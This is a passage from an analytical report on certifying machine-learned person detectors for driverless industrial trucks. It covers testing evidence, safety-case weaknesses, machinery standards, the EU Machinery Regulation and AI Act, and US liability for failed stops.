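The results for SMIRK's monitor are the most relevant to industrial sites. The monitor rejects detections that don't resemble the training images, so that the car does not brake for a cone or a box. Within 80 m, it reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. One of the three pedestrians in the verification data, a male construction worker, accounted for 92% of the additional misses. The network had detected him in those images, but the monitor rejected the detections. The training data contained only three adults, in casual and business clothes.

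This trade-off may be defensible in a car whose driver is watching the road. The SMIRK team reasoned that a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot prevent sudden needless braking. A driverless truck has nobody to brake when the system misses a person, so the same monitor could make the truck more dangerous. The team also switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person. A truck that has to detect people at 2.5 m would need the monitor to work within that range.

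Borg and colleagues have not shown how far their results apply to real vehicles, and they state that nobody should use SMIRK in one.

### Tests, injected faults, simulation and staged deployment

Physical tests give the most direct evidence about a truck's delay and braking, because they include its real tyres, load and floor. Fifty-nine stops without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the truck stops more than 95% of the time in those conditions. Such tests are useful for finding design errors, but the reliability they show is far below what PL d requires.

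In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault to see whether the truck responds as planned. They might freeze the camera image, delay it by 200 ms, cover half the lens or make an encoder report half the true speed. The Siemens engineers did this when they interrupted the radio link to their walking robot in four ways. Such tests are good evidence for the monitoring claim, but they do not show how often the faults occur in service. They also do not reveal functional insufficiencies, such as failing to detect a crouching worker when all the hardware is working correctly.

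Engineers can use simulation to test dangerous encounters without endangering anyone. A case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) used a simulated warehouse with four AGVs and an overhead robot. Software checked during operation whether the overhead robot kept far enough from a human operator. Because a simulator records everyone's exact position, engineers can test the distance rule separately from the sensors that would have to detect the person.

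Engineers can also calculate risk before they have built anything. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot, its perception system and the people near it as three sets of states, with probabilities of moving from one state to another. Adam, Ye and colleagues used the model to compare the benefits of a better, more expensive detector and a more elaborate warning system. A truck manufacturer could make the same comparison early on, although the answer would depend on the miss rates it assumed.

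Simulated images are weaker evidence about false stops. SMIRK's simulated scenes contained only what a script put there, so apart from a few plain shapes, the network had almost nothing to mistake for a person. A warehouse has coats on hooks, posters of people and half-wrapped pallets, any of which could cause a false stop. All of SMIRK's simulated pedestrians also returned the same radar signal, so the simulation left out misses caused by differences in that signal.

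Staged deployment gives a detector more responsibility as evidence accumulates. Simon Burton, then at Bosch, argued in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018) that a perfect argument will never be possible at the design stage. He proposed monitoring a learned function in the field and raising its safety requirements as the evidence improves. On a truck, the detector might first run without any control over the brakes, then trigger stops in addition to the scanner's, and only later control stops alone, in one fenced area at 0.5 m/s. The manufacturer should set the conditions for each stage in advance, or it may accept whatever results it has when the customer wants faster trucks.

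Published results from fault injection or staged deployment of learned detectors on industrial trucks are hard to find. Amazon's planned trials with 10 and then 120 robots would be an example of staged deployment.

### Can a tidy argument hide weak evidence?

The people who write a safety case usually choose its claims, tests and pass criteria, and they often want the product to go ahead. They can produce a clear argument that looks complete and confirms what they already believed. Ready-made templates make this easier. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates for autonomous systems with learned components, including one for a safety monitor. Templates help developers avoid forgetting a claim, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

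Such errors can survive even in a research project with no product to sell, as they did in SMIRK. Under one written requirement, the system may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table gives the limit as 3%. The complete system's result on the verification data was 2.3%, which meets the limit in the table but not the written requirement. Borg and colleagues report that all the requirements were met. The reviewers who had formally inspected the requirements came from the organizations that wrote the paper.

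A published safety case makes it possible to find such mistakes. Anyone can compare SMIRK's requirements with its results, but readers could not have found the mistakes from a certificate or a single accuracy score. Manufacturers, however, have reasons to keep their safety cases private. Borg and colleagues found that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

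Formal logic can expose gaps that human reviewers overlook. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) argued that an extra processing step would make up for a pedestrian detector's imprecise bounding boxes. When they translated the argument into a form that theorem-proving software could check, they found that it lacked some necessary claims. A proof of this kind shows that the conclusion follows from the claims, but it cannot show that the claims themselves are true, for example that somebody tested the brakes on a dusty floor.

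Two safety measures together can perform worse than one alone. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* reports that simulated trains did worse with both a map check and a program that had to confirm each detected signal than with the map check alone. An assessor should therefore ask for a test of the combination, even if each measure has good results of its own.

An independent assessor can also help by trying to defeat the claims, starting with the doubts in the last column of the claim tree. The assessor can choose test subjects, clothing and postures that the developers have not seen. For SMIRK, testing with a few more simulated people in workwear might have shown whether the monitor's problem was limited to one construction worker.

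Experience in use can then correct what both the developers and the assessor overlooked. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that was found, after deployment, to have a new hazard in that it could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Its developers revised their original hazard analysis in response. A truck manufacturer could commit in advance to a similar response. For example, after one confirmed miss of a stationary person within 2.5 m, it would suspend the claim and return the stopping decision to the scanner until engineers had found the cause.

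## Certification and law

A certifier can establish that a truck's sensors, controller and brakes rarely break down, and grade its stopping function accordingly. The grade does not measure how often a neural network fails to recognize a person, and machinery standards do not yet include an agreed way to do so. From 20 January 2027, European law will require an independent assessment of some learned safety functions, but the experts writing the official guide had not agreed on the text about them by October 2026. US law requires no such assessment. It makes employers responsible for a safe workplace and largely leaves the courts to decide who pays when a truck fails to stop.

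### What a certifier grades

To give a stopping function a performance level under ISO 13849-1, a certifier examines five things:

| What the certifier grades | Scale | What it covers on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Category B, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Whether a single fault can disable the stop |
| Component life | Mean time to a dangerous failure (MTTFD), in years | How long a camera, processor or contactor lasts |
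| Fault diagnosis | Diagnostic coverage, in per cent | The share of dangerous faults that the system detects itself |
| Common causes | A checklist on which the design needs at least 65 of 100 points | Separate wiring, different technologies, protection against heat and interference |
| Systematic faults | Required methods, with no score | Mistakes in the specification, the circuit design or the software |

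The first four determine the number of dangerous failures per hour. Ding and colleagues describe the Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, in which either of two contactors can cut the power and the circuit detects at least 99% of its dangerous faults. These features put the design in Category 4, the highest category.

Frequent false stops wear out the components that stop the truck. For a contactor, the mean time to a dangerous failure in years is MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n), where B10D is the number of operations by which 10% of such contactors have failed dangerously and n is the number of operations a year. Suppose B10D is 1.3 million and the truck works 7,000 hours a year. At 20 stops an hour, MTTFD is 93 years. If false stops raise the total to 60 an hour, MTTFD falls to 31 years, and the contactor is due for replacement after about three years instead of nine.

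None of these calculations includes a network's misses, because a network can miss a person when no component has failed.

A persistent miss is closest to a systematic fault. Software does not wear out, so the standard assigns it no failure rate and instead requires developers to write a specification, review the design and test the program against the specification. For a learned detector, the training data replace most of that specification. Kurzidem and colleagues found that current machinery standards mainly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software. They give little guidance on which models to use, how to reduce functional insufficiencies or which metrics would show that the result is safe.

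### Detecting a test object

Sensor standards do require detection tests, but with objects. IEC 61496 covers light curtains, safety laser scanners and similar equipment, and sorts them into types by how well they keep working despite faults and interference. Laser scanners are normally Type 3, which suits PL d. The manufacturer also declares a detection capability, for example that a light curtain detects a rod 30 mm thick anywhere between its posts. A tester checks this with test pieces.

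A light curtain that detects the test rod will also detect an arm. But detecting the rod, like detecting the test cylinders used for trucks, is not evidence that a neural network recognizes people.

Even conventional protective devices can depend on what people wear. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records a discussion of guidance on one such device, in which the European Trade Union Institute pointed out that in some cases workers had to wear special "detectable" clothing or lanyard connectors. If a truck had a similar requirement, a visiting lorry driver without these items would be unprotected.

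IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors that do not fit the existing product standards, including combinations of sensors. The manufacturer must specify what the sensor detects and under which conditions, and show how dependable detection remains when conditions such as light or dust change. The specification then links the result to a performance level, and Kurzidem and colleagues used it to assign one to their network. This comes closer to what a learned detector needs, because the manufacturer could specify "a kneeling adult in dark clothing" instead of a black cylinder. Developers still have to work out how many kneeling adults to test and how to allow for misses that recur from image to image.

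### Guidance on AI, and the requirements to follow

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the international guidance on AI in safety functions. It distinguishes three uses of AI, all of which can occur on the same truck. A learned detector may trigger the brakes, a conventional scanner may protect people from a truck that AI steers, and engineers may use AI to develop the safety function, for instance to generate test images.

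TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional properties and methods that make up for the difference. For Class III, no such methods are known. A neural network that detects people would be Class II at best, so its developers would have to justify their own set of methods. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, an explanation by a certification company, notes that the document gives guidance but sets no mandatory requirements. Certifiers can therefore use it to improve the questions they ask about a detector, but they cannot grade the detector against it.

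Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, and ISO/IEC gives Part 1 that title. BSI says the specification covers the same three uses and adds the effect of security threats on safety and details specific to machine learning. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Kurzidem and colleagues, whose institute helps to write the specification, say that developers cannot yet apply it. ISO/IEC does not appear to have published it since, so its requirements for learned detectors are not settled.

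### What existing certificates cover

A certificate for a "safe" camera can mean that its electronics meet a performance level, that it detects a specified object, or that it recognizes people. A truck buyer who wants to replace a scanner with a learned detector needs all three assurances and a statement of the conditions under which they hold.

The best-known certified 3D sensors work by measuring where things are. SICK's safeVisionary2, a time-of-flight camera introduced in 2022, is rated at PL c and signals when something enters a set volume. It can cover the space above a scanner's plane, but ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for detecting people, so it could not replace the scanner by itself. Pilz's SafetyEYE and Veo Robotics' FreeMove, two earlier systems used around fixed machines, reached PL d. SafetyEYE monitored set zones from above with three cameras. FreeMove used several depth cameras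 around a robot and treated any space hidden from them as possibly occupied. All three systems can protect a kneeling worker without recognizing a person, as long as part of the worker is in the monitored space.

Learned detectors certified to recognize people are much less common, if they exist at all. In April 2025, the European standards bodies' representative told the Commission's expert group that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines. He also knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote in 2026 that technical and legal difficulties still kept AI out of safety-critical environments. Manufacturers may have obtained certificates since then. A buyer should check whether such a certificate gives a miss rate for people and lists the postures, clothing, distances and lighting used to measure it, because a performance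 level alone could apply only to the computer.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the changes up to July 2026, and none of them postpones this date. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For six categories, according to a European Parliament summary, they must use a notified body, which is a testing organization authorized by a member state.

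Two of the categories concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensures a safety function. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. The European Union's definition of a safety component includes software, so a person-detection program sold on its own can fall under the first category.

When a system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). On a truck, it would examine the detector but not necessarily the tyres, the load or the floor, so the manufacturer's own assessment has to cover whether the system detects obstacles far enough away for the truck to stop.

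A certificate is valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about changes that could affect the approval, which probably include retraining a network.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

Most developers train a detector, fix its weights and install the same version on every truck, so the network does not learn in operation. Because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", it is unclear whether a notified body must assess such a network.

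The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that whether a system counts as self-evolving under the Regulation depends on what it can do, not just on when it learns. On this reading, a network with fixed weights may count if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessment services, so it would benefit from a broad reading. In a longer article (2025), Intertek acknowledges that most deployed models are static.

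The best argument against counting a frozen network as "self-evolving" is the wording of the rule. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image. Every learned detector responds to images it has not seen before, so if that counted as evolving, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning". The purpose of the rule supports the broader reading. Hardly anyone would let a safety function rewrite itself during a shift, so a rule limited to systems that do so would exempt nearly every detector on the market, including those whose misses are hardest to predict. The narrow reading fits the words better, but a manufacturer would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

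The answer matters more to truck makers than to companies that sell detectors. Devices that detect people are on a second list in the Regulation, known as Part B. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). (Harmonised standards are European standards that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply with the law.)

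| How the learned detector reaches the market | If a frozen network counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate product | A notified body assesses it | A notified body assesses it unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Built into the manufacturer's own truck | A notified body assesses the detector | The manufacturer can assess the whole truck itself |

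Participants at that meeting worried that existing standards only partly cover the AI requirements. For now, a separately sold detector will therefore probably need assessment by a notified body under either reading. A truck maker that builds its own detector could avoid that assessment if the narrow reading is right.

The Commission is preparing a guide to help interpret the Regulation. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the text on AI still lacked the editorial group's full approval in October, and that the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. On 5 November, the expert group approved four chapters, on subjects such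 as vibration and seat belts. The guide will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle how the Regulation should be interpreted.

IBF Solutions reports that four industry associations, including the one for materials-handling equipment, asked the EU to postpone both machine-learning categories. The amendments up to July 2026 did not postpone them.

### The AI Act after July 2026

Until July 2026, a learned detector on a truck was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation on matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious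 incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French body concerned with workplace accidents, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because workers can die if AI that protects them fails. Whether protection weakens depends mainly on requirements the Commission has yet to write, and the law obliges it to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

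Notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions from January 2027, more than 18 months before the detailed AI requirements apply. Under their own 2025 guidance, they should check such systems against the AI Act, but the Act no longer applies to machinery in that way. Once standards written for the AI Act exist, manufacturers may use them as a substitute.

The AI Act still determines which systems are "high-risk", and the new requirements will cover only those. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment before the July change, gives the example of a vision system, similar to a truck's detector, that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Under the draft, this system is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent injury.

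The manufacturer's instructions and advertising help to establish a system's purpose. An extra camera sold as protection for pedestrians may therefore be a safety component, even if a certified scanner would stop the truck anyway. A system sold only to improve efficiency can also qualify if its failure would endanger people, such as a pallet detector that can cancel a scanner's stop. The draft counts false negatives as failures, but the failure rate under ISO 13849-1 does not include them.

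A safety component is high-risk only if the product also belongs to a category that requires third-party assessment. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving, a detector built into a truck would probably not be subject to the 2028 requirements or need assessment by a notified body.

### Who answers for a failed stop in the United States

OSHA has no standard specifically for driverless trucks. Its rules on powered industrial trucks are mostly written for trucks with drivers. For hazards those rules don't cover, it relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

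To defend a citation under this clause, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. Suppose a truck's manual warns that its sensors cannot reliably detect kneeling people, and the site sends it down an aisle where staff kneel to stock the bottom shelves. The warning would help show that the employer knew of the hazard, and a barrier or a separate delivery time would be a feasible remedy. If nobody knew that the truck could miss kneeling people, OSHA would find a citation harder to defend.

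B56.5 and the R15.08 series are voluntary unless a contract or local rule makes them binding. OSHA can still use them as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard and knows how to reduce it. Employers therefore take a legal risk if they ignore these standards, although compliance does not rule out a citation.

An injured employee normally receives workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault. In return, the employee usually cannot sue the employer. The employee can still sue other companies, such as the manufacturer or the integrator, under state law. The table gives the likely outcome in four cases, although states differ and several parties can share the blame.

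| Why the truck did not stop | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|
| The detector missed a kneeling worker within its stated operating conditions | The truck or detector manufacturer, for a defective design or an inadequate warning |
| The integrator set a protective field that was too short | The integrator, for negligence |
| The site muted the scanner to avoid false stops | The employer, through an OSHA citation and workers' compensation |
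| The site used the truck in a cold store that the manual excluded | Mainly the employer, and possibly the manufacturer if it could have foreseen and prevented the misuse |

In a design-defect case, the parties often dispute whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. A lawyer might ask why the truck had no independent scanner, or why it restarted without a person's confirmation. A certificate is useful evidence that the manufacturer took care, but it seldom settles the case. A certificate that covers only the electronics does not rebut the claim that the neural network could not recognize a kneeling person.

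The injured worker also has to show what the truck detected. The EU Regulation will require the control systems of autonomous machinery to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, but does not clearly require them to keep the original images. US federal law has no comparable rule for driverless trucks, so the evidence may be limited to what the manufacturer chose to store.
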